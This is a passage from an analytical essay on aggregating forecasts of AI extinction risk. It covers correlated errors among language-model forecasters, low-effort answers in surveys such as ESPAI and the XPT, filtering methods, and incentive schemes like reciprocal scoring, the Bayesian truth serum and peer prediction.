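The figure probably overstates how far the models share errors of judgement, because Spiro measured errors against actual outcomes, which depend partly on chance. If every event had a true probability of 50% and two forecasters each answered 40% or 60% at random, their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their mistakes were unrelated. Both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Chance doesn't explain all of the models' error, though, since the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, while the models did worse, scoring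 between 0.161 and 0.183. If the community's score is treated as the unavoidable part of the error, the models' correlation falls to roughly 0.5. Averaging any number of models would then still help no more than averaging two independent ones.

### Adding AI forecasters to human crowds

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, an early study, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the median forecast of 12 language models and the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. But the test had only 31 questions, too few to show that the two crowds were equally good.

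In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 models on 94 questions that resolved after all of them had finished training. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. On a larger set of 208 questions, the models' average had about twice the Brier score of Manifold's prices, even when he used prices from the date of the newest models' training cutoff. His models had to answer from memory, whereas many forecasting systems can search for news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters in October 2025. In May 2026, Metaculus's professional forecasters still outperformed individual bots.

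A less accurate forecaster can still improve a crowd if its errors are different. When Douven used earlier questions to learn a weight for each model, the score on the 94 questions improved to 0.241. A model's weight was related to how independent its errors were, but hardly at all to its own accuracy. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions. Excluding Grok 4, which was only third in individual accuracy, reduced the team's accuracy far more than excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts were similar to each other. The researchers work for a forecasting company and chose the team using the same questions they scored it on, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

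Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) formed 16 groups from 70 AI forecasters and tested whether weaker models could together match the strongest in their group. With learned weights, at least one pair matched it in 11 groups, at least one trio in 12, and at least one team of four or five in 11. These figures overstate the chance of success for someone who must choose a team in advance, because a group counted if any of its teams succeeded. Only 28% of all pairs matched the strongest model in their group.

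The most accurate language models may not be the most useful ones to add to a human crowd. Peng and colleagues cite research by Jeddi and others showing that more accurate models also agree more with human crowds. Combining people and models can also reduce accuracy. In a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best human and the best model combined did worse than the model alone. Averaging in a second forecaster helps only if that forecaster's independence makes up for any lack of accuracy.

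Models can also influence a human crowd's forecast indirectly, when people consult them before answering. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made human forecasters more accurate. But if forecasters all consult the same few models, their errors could become more alike, and the crowd's accuracy might improve less than that of its members. Spiro looked for signs that models had influenced forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but not significantly more than their general movement towards the correct outcome would explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one he estimated, and it covered a period when few forecasters regularly consulted models.

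## Low-effort answers

A low-effort answer is one given with so little thought that it is little or no evidence of what the person believes. Some respondents enter a default, repeat a number they have just seen, or click something to reach the next page. This problem is separate from shared errors, which can mislead a crowd even when everyone in it has thought about the question.

Whether an answer is low-effort depends on how someone produced it, which an analyst can't tell from the number alone. Suppose an AI researcher, an accountant and a student all put the chance of extinction from AI at 50%. The researcher has studied the subject for years. The accountant knows little about AI but thought for ten minutes and found no reason to favour either outcome. The student wanted to finish the survey. The researcher and the accountant have both reported a belief, so their answers belong in any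 account of what the group thinks, however extreme or uninformed. The student's answer doesn't belong there because it doesn't report a belief.

ESPAI takes about 15 minutes, according to AI Impacts, so most respondents probably spend no more than a minute or two on extinction. Participants in the XPT had months, so nearly every ESPAI answer is quick by comparison.

### The forms they take

For small risks, the most damaging habit is answering 50% to mean "don't know". In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who write 50 are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which can mean that they have no idea. More people answered 50 when they had to write in a number than when they marked a point on a printed scale, which suggests that not all of them held a settled belief. In a 1997 survey, thousands of American 15- and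 16-year-olds estimated their own chance of dying within a year. Their average estimate was nearly 20%, though the true rate was below 0.1%, and unusually many answered exactly 50%.

Round numbers are poor evidence of low effort unless someone uses only 0%, 50% and 100% through a whole survey. A researcher who thinks the probability is somewhere between 4% and 12% loses little accuracy by writing 10%, and writing 8.3% would suggest a precision she doesn't have.

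Copying a displayed estimate does no immediate harm to a median, but it makes the median slow to move. Suppose a site shows a median of 5% and 40% of its forecasters have copied it. The median can't rise until more than half of all forecasts are above 5%, which requires more than 83% of the other forecasters. The copies also make forecasters appear to agree more than they do.

People can copy other people's estimates even without a running tally. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the experts' median was 3%. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had taken the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known 10% estimate as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to exceed it. That may be so, but participants whose answers ended up near the earlier estimates might also have found them persuasive.

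Another participant thought that about an eighth of their group had used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps towards catastrophe, with their own numbers. This takes some work, but the numbers entered can still be default guesses. Someone with no idea about any of six steps might enter 50% for each and get 1.6%, or enter 60% and get 4.7%, and either result would look like a considered estimate.

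An old forecast is a borderline case of a low-effort answer. Someone may have thought hard about a Metaculus question in 2021 and never returned, but the site may still count their answer as a current opinion. Quoting the XPT's forecasts as present-day views also treats old answers as current, since they all stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

Jokes and false answers distort results most when the true number is close to zero. In a Pew Research Center online survey that anyone could join, 12% of respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. One forecaster in the XPT gave an answer of less than 100 for the number of future humans who will ever live. This could have been a joke or a typing error, or the forecaster may have been counting in billions.

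### What a few fifties do to an average

Suppose nine careful people give these estimates:

1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 7%, 12%

Their mean is 4% and their median is 3%. A tenth person joins and answers 50% to mean "don't know". The mean more than doubles, to

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%

while the median rises only to 3.5%. If c is the share of such answers, and all the careful estimates are below 50%, the median of the whole group is the careful answer at percentile 50 ÷ (1 − c). With a tenth of the group answering 50%, that is about the 56th percentile of the careful answers.

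| Share answering 50% to mean "don't know" | Mean of all answers | Where the median falls among the careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 50th percentile |
| One tenth | 8.6% | 56th percentile |
| Three tenths | 17.8% | 71st percentile |
| More than half | Over 27% | The median is 50% |

When three tenths of respondents have no opinion, their answers account for more than four-fifths of the mean. If the careful answers have the same spread as the nine above, the median is 5%. The answers from people with no opinion therefore raise the median well above 3% too, but it is much closer than the mean to what the careful respondents think.

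Careless answers of 0% lower the mean far less than careless answers of 50% raise it. If careful answers averaged 4% and a tenth of the group carelessly answered 0%, the mean would fall only to 3.6%. If the careless tenth were split evenly between 0% and 50%, their answers would cancel out in the median but raise the mean to 6.1%. When the risk is small, careless answers will therefore usually inflate the mean, even if high ones are no more common than low ones. Low-effort zeros have a larger effect on the geometric mean of odds, because a single one can reduce it to zero.

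The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much low-effort answers could affect ESPAI's results. Across the three wordings in 2024, the mean was 18.2%. If 10% of respondents had written 50% without meaning it, the mean of everyone else would be 14.7%. That is still high, so these answers are unlikely to account for most of the mean. The combined median is more sensitive to them in this case, because only 51% of the answers were 10% or more. If just over 2% of respondents had entered 50% to mean "don't know", removing them would take the median below 10%.

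### How the ESPAI median doubled

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to ESPAI's general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean, according to Portfolio, rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubled median seems to show a sudden change of mind, but the mean rose by only about an eighth, which looks more like a slight drift.

The likely reason, as with the gap between wordings in 2023, is that few people choose a number between 5% and 10%. If 51 of 100 respondents answer 5% or less, some of them exactly 5%, and the other 49 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two people then change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

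The quartiles are round numbers too. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives them as 1%, 10% and 25% for the 2024 survey. A small change in opinion can leave any of these figures unchanged or move it a long way.

An analyst can reduce the jumps in the median by treating each round number as a range. Suppose "5%" means anything from 3% to 7.5%, "10%" means 7.5% to 15%, a fifth of respondents give each answer, and answers are spread evenly within each range. Across the three wordings, about 47% of respondents answered 10% or more in 2023 and 51% did in 2024, so the median would be about 6.8% in 2023 and 7.9% in 2024. The ranges and the fifths are guesses, so these figures should not replace the published medians. But the increase of about a sixth is much closer to the change in the mean than to a doubling.

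Because so many people answered exactly 10%, the difference between "more than 10%" and "at least 10%" also matters. IFLScience quotes the 2023 study as reporting that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave "a greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment. That can't be literally right, because if 51.4% had answered above 10%, the median for that wording would have been above 10% too, and none of the three medians was. The correct phrase is "at least 10%", which Grace and colleagues use in their abstract. The same news story called the 5% median a mean, understating the actual mean by a factor of three.

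Rounding at the bottom of the scale hardly affects the mean or the median. Katja Grace wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. But even if a third of respondents wrote 1% and meant zero, the mean would drop by only a third of a percentage point, and the median wouldn't change.

None of this shows that ESPAI respondents were careless, because sincere respondents who round their answers would produce the same jump. Before the survey, AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud as they answered, which is one of the few ways to observe how people arrive at a number.

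### What participants say about effort

Several participants in the XPT were unimpressed by it, even though its long deadlines, written reasoning and prizes should have encouraged effort. One complained of "a lot of low effort participation", including people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Such forecasts are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Another had seen similar entries and concluded that the superforecasters had not been selected very strictly. A participant whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster said he wasn't one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

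Participants also seem to have put in less effort as the tournament went on. One superforecaster wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. The organisers had asked everyone to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more of the 59, which left little time for the few disagreements that mattered most. By the time experts and superforecasters met, participants no longer had to post in the forum. However, one person recalled that the best discussions came late in the tournament.

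These are the recollections of a handful of people out of 169, mostly from comments under blog posts, where people with complaints are more likely to write. They saw only their own groups. Only a large number of careless entries would move the published medians far. If a tenth of the superforecasters had carelessly answered 50% on AI extinction, the median would be at about the 56th percentile of the other superforecasters' answers. The testimony is better evidence that not all 169 people thought hard for four months than that careless answers distorted the medians.

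Linch, a forecaster who had commented on Metaculus's extinction questions, pointed out that users have no incentive to do well on them and get no useful feedback. Some users had joked about entering low numbers because nobody will be scored if everyone is dead, though he hoped they didn't mean it.

Linch also thought that one of his comments had "arguably" changed the community's estimate by about 10%. He didn't specify whether he meant ten percentage points or a tenth of the estimate, which on a forecast of 2% would be just 0.2 points. A crowd that had thought little might follow whoever wrote at length, but a thoughtful crowd should also respond to a good argument, so a shift after a comment doesn't prove carelessness.

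The site's own numbers are a stronger reason for doubt. At one time, the forecast on its most active question on the subject was a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute quoted a figure of 1.9% for extinction through AI alone, about six times as high, even though extinction through AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. The two figures may come from different dates and different users, so individual forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent, but a crowd that had considered both questions together wouldn't have left the contradiction in place.

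### One click on an ambiguous statement

Answering a forum poll takes even less effort than making a Metaculus forecast, and careful readers are often unsure how to respond to the statement. In 2025, the organiser of a poll on an effective altruism forum asked readers to place themselves on a slider between "disagree" and "agree" for several statements. He told them it was acceptable to vote on "vibes".

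One statement was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 is more likely than not. A voter who put the chance at about 40% noticed that he could justify two very different answers. He was fairly sure the statement was false, which suggested strong disagreement, but 40% is close to an even chance, which suggested an answer near the middle of the slider. He chose weak disagreement. He hadn't read the post's definition of AGI, a set of Metaculus criteria that included a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. He later said that 50% or more would be fair on that definition. Another voter wouldn't have been surprised if AI had already met the criteria.

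The statement "Bioweapons are an existential risk" caused more confusion. One voter agreed because the risk was clearly above zero. Another placed the midpoint of the slider at a risk of 1 in 30. Someone who believed the risk was 2% would agree by the first standard and disagree by the second. Voters also differed on whether to count weapons designed with AI. The organiser said afterwards that for a proper debate he would have asked whether the extinction risk this century was more than 5%.

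These voters were careful enough to explain their votes, but the votes still can't be compared with one another. Those who voted without commenting may have been careless, or may have had a clear view and not wanted to explain it, and a vote count doesn't distinguish the two. A question that specified a number, a date and a definition would help more than extra effort from the voters.

### Preventing low-effort answers

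An organiser can make copying harder by hiding the crowd's estimate until people have entered their own. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions several times. Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together without becoming collectively more accurate. Hiding the estimate probably helps less for extinction forecasts than it did in that experiment, because the spread of forecasts on Metaculus didn't narrow noticeably as crowds grew, and an organiser can't hide the 5% and 10% figures that respondents have already read in the news.

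Requiring a written reason stops respondents from answering in a second, but it also drives away busy people, who may hold different views from those who stay. The requirement may have only a limited effect, since careless numbers appeared in the XPT despite its prizes for good rationales. Scoring the explanations can identify some poor forecasts, but a good explanation is weaker evidence of thought than it used to be, because a respondent can now ask a language model to write a plausible paragraph in seconds. Paying for effort raises separate problems when no outcome will ever settle the question.

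Old forecasts could expire after, say, a year unless the forecaster confirms them. This would remove forgotten forecasts, but on a question about 2100 it would also remove those of people who had thought carefully, hadn't changed their minds and saw no reason to log in again. The remaining forecasts would come disproportionately from people who visit the site often. Metaculus takes a milder approach and gives newer forecasts more weight.

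### Detecting them afterwards

Attention checks are the standard tool for catching low-effort answers in online surveys. The organiser includes an instruction such as "choose 'strongly agree' here" and discards anyone who doesn't follow it. Many people who give worthless answers still pass. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), the Pew Research Center identified these people mostly from signs such as nonsensical written replies, and found that 84% of them passed an attention check and 87% passed a check meant to catch people who answer too fast.

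In the example where a tenth of respondents carelessly answer 50%, if 84% of the careless people pass the check and 3% of the careful ones fail it by misreading an instruction, the check removes 16 careless people and 27 careful ones out of 1,000 respondents. The mean falls from 8.6% to 8.0%. Removing all the careless people and no one else would have lowered it to 4%.

Respondents who fail attention checks may also differ from the rest. Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, found that passing the checks was related to age, race and education. Deleting those who fail therefore changes whose opinions the survey describes. The researchers recommended showing the results at different levels of attention instead of excluding respondents. AI has since weakened the checks further. Sean Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent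 from a language model, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks.

Response times are an especially unreliable sign of carelessness in surveys on AI risk. Someone who has argued about extinction for years can type an answer in three seconds, faster than someone who is making one up. A rule against fast answers would remove both careless answers and considered ones like this. That could lower the overall estimate, because the people in ESPAI who had thought most about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

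A coherence check tests whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. If someone gives extinction by 2030 a higher probability than extinction by 2050, at least one number is wrong, whatever the person believes. People with sincere but extreme views can pass the check, since answers of 60% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 are consistent. However, someone who answers 50% to every question also passes. Careful people can make mistakes too, so the check is best used to ask people to review inconsistent answers.

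### Filters that remove the wrong people

When an organiser has no such checks, the analyst has only the answers to work with. The analyst can trim them, which means discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest before taking the mean. With the nine careful estimates and one 50%, removing the highest and lowest answers gives a mean of 4.4%, close to the true 4%. If three tenths of the group had answered 50%, trimming a tenth from each end would keep most of those answers, and the mean would still be about 16%.

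But if the tenth person had meant 50%, the group's mean would be 8.6%, and the trimmed figure of 4.4% would be about half that. People do disagree that much about AI extinction. Leaving out seven XPT participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. Trimming 5% from each end would remove everybody above 37%, some of whom may have thought harder than the rest. The zeros aren't necessarily careless either. One participant recalled a teammate who held that extinction couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. Most forecasters would reject that premise, but zero follows from it, and a survey of what people believe should count it.

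A mixture model lets the analyst discount careless answers without deleting any. The analyst assumes that respondents fall into two groups, a careful one whose estimates follow a smooth curve and a careless one whose answers pile up at 50%. The analyst then estimates the size of each group. Suppose 3% of respondents answer 40%, 2% answer 60% and 12% answer 50%. A smooth curve would put about 2.5% of respondents at 50%, so the model assigns the other 9.5% to the careless group. Each answer of 50% then has a 79% chance of being careless, and the analyst gives it about a fifth of the usual weight.

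Other information, such as response time, can sharpen this estimate. If careless people answer quickly 60% of the time and careful people 20% of the time, a quick answer of 50% has a 92% chance of being careless, and a slow one has a 66% chance. But all these figures assume that careful answers form a smooth curve, and they don't when people round. Someone who believes 45% or 55% may well write 50%, and the model counts many such people as careless.

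Suppose 1,000 people take a survey, and 855 of them give careful answers that average 4%. Another 45 sincerely believe 50%, and the remaining 100 write 50% to mean "don't know". The 900 people with an opinion have a mean of 6.3%. Keeping every answer gives a mean of 10.7%. Deleting every 50% gives a mean of 4.0%, but also removes the 45 people who are most worried.

No calculation on the numbers alone can separate the 45 from the 100, but a follow-up question might. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked people who answer 50% to some of its questions whether they think the event is about equally likely to happen or not, or are just unsure. The same follow-up would add very little to an AI survey, because only the 145 people who answered 50% would see it. Some would still click at random, but the rest would say which kind of 50% they meant.

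## Rewarding honest effort when no outcome will be observed

Organisers usually reward careful forecasts by scoring them against outcomes, but they can't score forecasts of human extinction by 2100 this way. Economists and computer scientists have designed rewards that depend on other people's answers instead. The objection to all of these designs is that if everyone can name the same obvious number, they can agree on it without effort or knowledge.

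### Why a bet on extinction fails

Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out if AI causes human extinction, but a contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives has some value. At 4% interest, a certain dollar in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents in 2026. Suppose traders multiply that by the probability of survival. The XPT experts' 3% risk makes the contract worth 5.32 cents, and the superforecasters' 0.38% makes it worth 5.47 cents. A trader who agrees with the superforecasters and buys at 5.32 cents can expect to beat ordinary interest by only 2.7% over the whole 74 years, or less than 0.04% a year. A small trading fee would cancel that gain. A fall in interest rates from 4% to 3.95% would raise the price by 3.6%, which is enough to hide a change in perceived risk as large as the difference between the two groups.

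Even this calculation overstates how well the market can measure the risk. Money in a savings account would also be useless after extinction, so a trader choosing between the account and the contract needs to consider only futures in which humanity survives. The contract pays $1 in all of them, so she should value it at 5.5 cents whatever she thinks the risk is.

A sceptic could instead pay a worried person $100 now, to be repaid in 2100 if humanity survives. At 4% interest, the fair repayment would be about $1,820. This appeals to the worried person only if she spends the money before any catastrophe, since any money she saves is useful only if humanity survives, and then she has to repay it. Both people would also probably be dead by 2100.

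### Predicting another group's median

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
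3. The organiser pays more for a smaller squared difference between the prediction and that median.

Someone who believes the risk is 1% but expects the other group's median to be 3% should answer 3%. The method therefore reveals her own belief only if she expects the others to share it. Karger and colleagues argue that good forecasters will expect other good forecasters to study the evidence and reach the most accurate answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls that answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. A widely reported figure such as 5% can be a Schelling point too.

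In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to give their own estimates and to predict other participants' forecasts. Among the 20% of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts, the median estimate of AI extinction risk was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues support their argument with a model in which a forecaster's payoff is

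−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the true value and f̄ is everyone's average forecast. She cares about the truth to degree α, the prize for matching the others has size π, and effort e costs her C(e). Her effort gives her an unbiased estimate of θ with variance 1/e. If she has no other information, that estimate is also her best guess of what others will say, so she reports it. If each unit of effort costs c, her best level of effort is

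e = √((α + π) ÷ c)

When α and c both equal 1, raising the prize from 0 to 3 doubles her effort and halves the variance of her estimate.

The result depends on forecasters having no shared information beforehand. Suppose instead that everyone has seen a published figure of 5%, and that one forecaster's own research points to 1%. If the two sources are equally reliable, her honest estimate is 3%. But she knows the others have seen the 5% too, so a prize for matching them pulls her towards it. Let r be the prize's share of her total motivation, π ÷ (α + π). When everyone reasons this way, the weight she gives her own research is

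(1 − r) ÷ (2 − r)

With α = 1 and π = 3, that weight is one fifth and she answers 4.2%. If she cares only about the prize, the weight is zero, so she answers 5% and has no reason to do the research. This matches a theoretical result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, which Karger and colleagues cite, that paying people to agree elicits only what is common knowledge among them.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. The forecasters win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all give the same answer, whichever of the three it is, they are in what game theorists call an equilibrium: nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, because doing so would lose the prize for everybody.

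They reply that one conscientious forecaster can eliminate the lazy equilibria. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always works hard, they can win only by finding the answer that hard work produces. This works only if the prize is worth the effort and everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI extinction. After months of debate, the medians of the XPT's experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight, so Bob could work hard and not know what Anna would say.

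Forecasters might also withhold information they think the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that people can look up, but not with disagreements over how to interpret the same arguments.

For the main experiment, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, finished too quickly or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100. In another, the prize went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters.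 In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery.

| Group | Participants | Median error, in standard deviations from the control group's mean | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Lower figures mean smaller errors. Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes, and both beat the lottery. On a second measure, which used participants' full ranges, scoring on outcomes did slightly better. That measure is hard to interpret because it added up the squared distances between the outcome and each point in the range, which penalises participants who honestly report a wide range.

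This is good evidence that people will try to match a respected panel, but it was an easy test for the method. The outcomes were less than four weeks away, and the superforecasters had been promised prizes for predicting them accurately, an incentive that no XPT participant had when forecasting for 2100.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams reached similar answers, which the researchers say hold up well in hindsight. Convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the teams were paid for converging.

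### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward people for honestly reporting an unpopular opinion. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The organiser then rewards answers that are "more common than collectively predicted". The score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

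where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn more if they predict the shares well.

The method works because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the share of researchers who are concerned about AI is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, a concerned researcher gives a 75% chance that the share is 60%, and so predicts that 50% of her colleagues are concerned. An unconcerned researcher gives a 33% chance that it is 60%, and predicts that 33% are concerned. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

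| True share concerned | Score for answering "concerned" | Score for answering "unconcerned" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

The concerned researcher expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, for telling the truth and −0.19 for lying. Her unconcerned colleague expects 0.05 for telling the truth and −0.28 for lying. Honesty is best for both, even if one of them suspects that she is in the minority.

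These figures are based on the assumptions that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the field and updates them correctly, and that the crowd is very large. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium of the original method, but not of a later version for small groups, in which people earn the maximum if they all give the same answer.

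The truth serum is better suited to revealing hidden opinions than to improving difficult forecasts. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, and the incentive increased the number of admissions. The psychologists already knew what they had done, so they only had to answer honestly. AI researchers who hide their estimates for fear of ridicule might likewise become more candid, but an honest estimate of extinction risk can still come from someone who has barely thought about it.

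### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can help an analyst choose between answers. Suppose 60% of a group answers "yes", but people had expected 75% to do so. "No" is then surprisingly popular, with 40% of the answers instead of the expected 25%, so the analyst chooses it even though the majority answered "yes". MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* traces the approach to a 2017 paper by Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy.

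A common example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicts.

Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say "yes" if that were the right answer and 60% would if it were wrong. Their predictions of the "yes" share must then lie between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, it is below the average prediction, so the right answer is "no".

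The rule is unsuitable for estimating a small risk because it chooses an answer rather than producing a probability. If a survey asked whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, 5% of respondents might say yes when the group had expected 3%. The rule would then select "yes", although 95% had said no. It also assumes that people's opinions today would differ noticeably depending on whether extinction will happen by 2100, and that respondents know how they would differ. Neither assumption is plausible for an event so far away.

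### Rewarding agreement across several tasks

Peer prediction methods reward a person by comparing her report with other people's. In an uninformative equilibrium, everybody gives answers that don't depend on what they know, such as always saying "low risk". Dasgupta and Ghosh remove the reward for this by using several tasks.

Suppose two reviewers read reports of AI incidents and classify each as serious or minor. For one incident that both have reviewed, the reward is

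A − [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

A is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Among incidents that only one of them reviewed, a and b are the shares that each called serious. The expression in brackets is how often they would agree by chance. If a is 20% and b is 30%, it is 0.62, so they earn 0.38 for agreeing and −0.62 for disagreeing. If both call everything minor, they earn nothing, because they would always agree by chance.

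If both reviewers work hard and are right with probability p, and a share P of incidents is truly serious, their expected reward is

2(2p − 1)² × P(1 − P)

Dasgupta and Ghosh give this formula without the factor of 2, which affects only the size of the payments. They prove that full effort and honesty form the equilibrium with the highest reward. But the reward shrinks when one answer is nearly always right. For reviewers who are right 90% of the time, it is 0.32 per incident if half the incidents are serious, 0.06 if 5% are, and 0.005 if 0.38% are, which is the superforecasters' estimate for extinction. At that rate, the organiser would have to multiply the payments by about 66 to provide the same incentive as when half the incidents are serious.

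Extinction forecasts also don't come in a series of similar tasks. An organiser could add questions about pandemics and nuclear war, but a forecaster's answers to them would be a poor guide to how often she should agree with others about AI.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) raises the more general objection that people can coordinate on an obvious feature that varies from task to task. Suppose students grade one another's essays, half of which are long, and everyone marks the long ones "good" and the short ones "bad" without reading them. The students always agree, but chance would produce agreement only half the time, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula gives a reward of 0.5 per essay. Careful students who are right 90% of the time would receive 0.32.

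Forecasters can also copy published estimates. If Metaculus shows a different number for each of ten risks, forecasters who copy all ten will agree closely across the set, and their answers will look informed because they vary from risk to risk.

Gao and colleagues prove that no peer-prediction method can make honest effort the most rewarding equilibrium in every setting if the organiser doesn't know in advance how people's information is distributed and never checks answers against a trusted source. When careful work takes effort, there are always settings in which everyone is better off basing their answers on a signal that is easier to get.

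They recommend checking a random share of the answers and paying a flat amount for the rest. Suppose careful grading costs a student effort worth $2, and earns $8 more than careless grading when a teacher checks it. She will work if the chance of a check is at least 25%. If the organiser replaces the flat payment with a reward for agreeing with classmates, all of whom grade by length, a careful student might lose $4 on each unchecked essay. The chance of a check, q, must then satisfy

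8q − 4(1 − q) ≥ 2

so it has to be at least 50%. For every peer-prediction method in the class they examined, Gao and colleagues found that adding it to random checks never reduced the amount of checking needed and could increase it.

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that in their scheme, even a small chance of a trusted reviewer on each task makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium. The result assumes reviewers share no signal that takes little effort to get. No trusted source exists for questions about extinction by 2100. An organiser could mix in questions that will resolve soon, but forecasters could tell from the dates which answers might be checked and save their effort for those.

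Experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported honestly and one in which they colluded. In that study, published in 2014, players of a repeated online game learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players without peer prediction were honest. The tasks in this literature mostly involve labelling, grading, reporting one's own conduct or forecasting the near future, so they provide little evidence about whether the rewards would improve estimates of a rare event decades away.

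### Markets that settle on their own final forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecaster in a sequence as a substitute for the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

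s × ln(q ÷ m) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − m))

where m is the forecast just before hers, q is her own and s is the final one.

Suppose the forecast stands at 5% and a forecaster lowers it to 3%. With rewards scaled up by $1,000, she earns about $10 if the final forecast is 2%, and loses about $6 if it returns to 5%. Copying the 5% would have earned her nothing either way. Copying is still an equilibrium, because someone who departs from a number that everyone else will repeat loses money. But it pays nothing to anyone after the first forecaster, so it is less attractive than honest forecasting.

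Forecasters could still profit by misleading the people who come after them. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster's evidence leads her to estimate 49%, but other evidence would have led her to say 99%. The next and final forecaster knows almost nothing and will believe whatever she reports. If she is paid only for how well her forecast matches the final one, she scores −0.69 for honestly reporting 49% and −0.06 for reporting 99%, because matching forecasts score better when they are confident.

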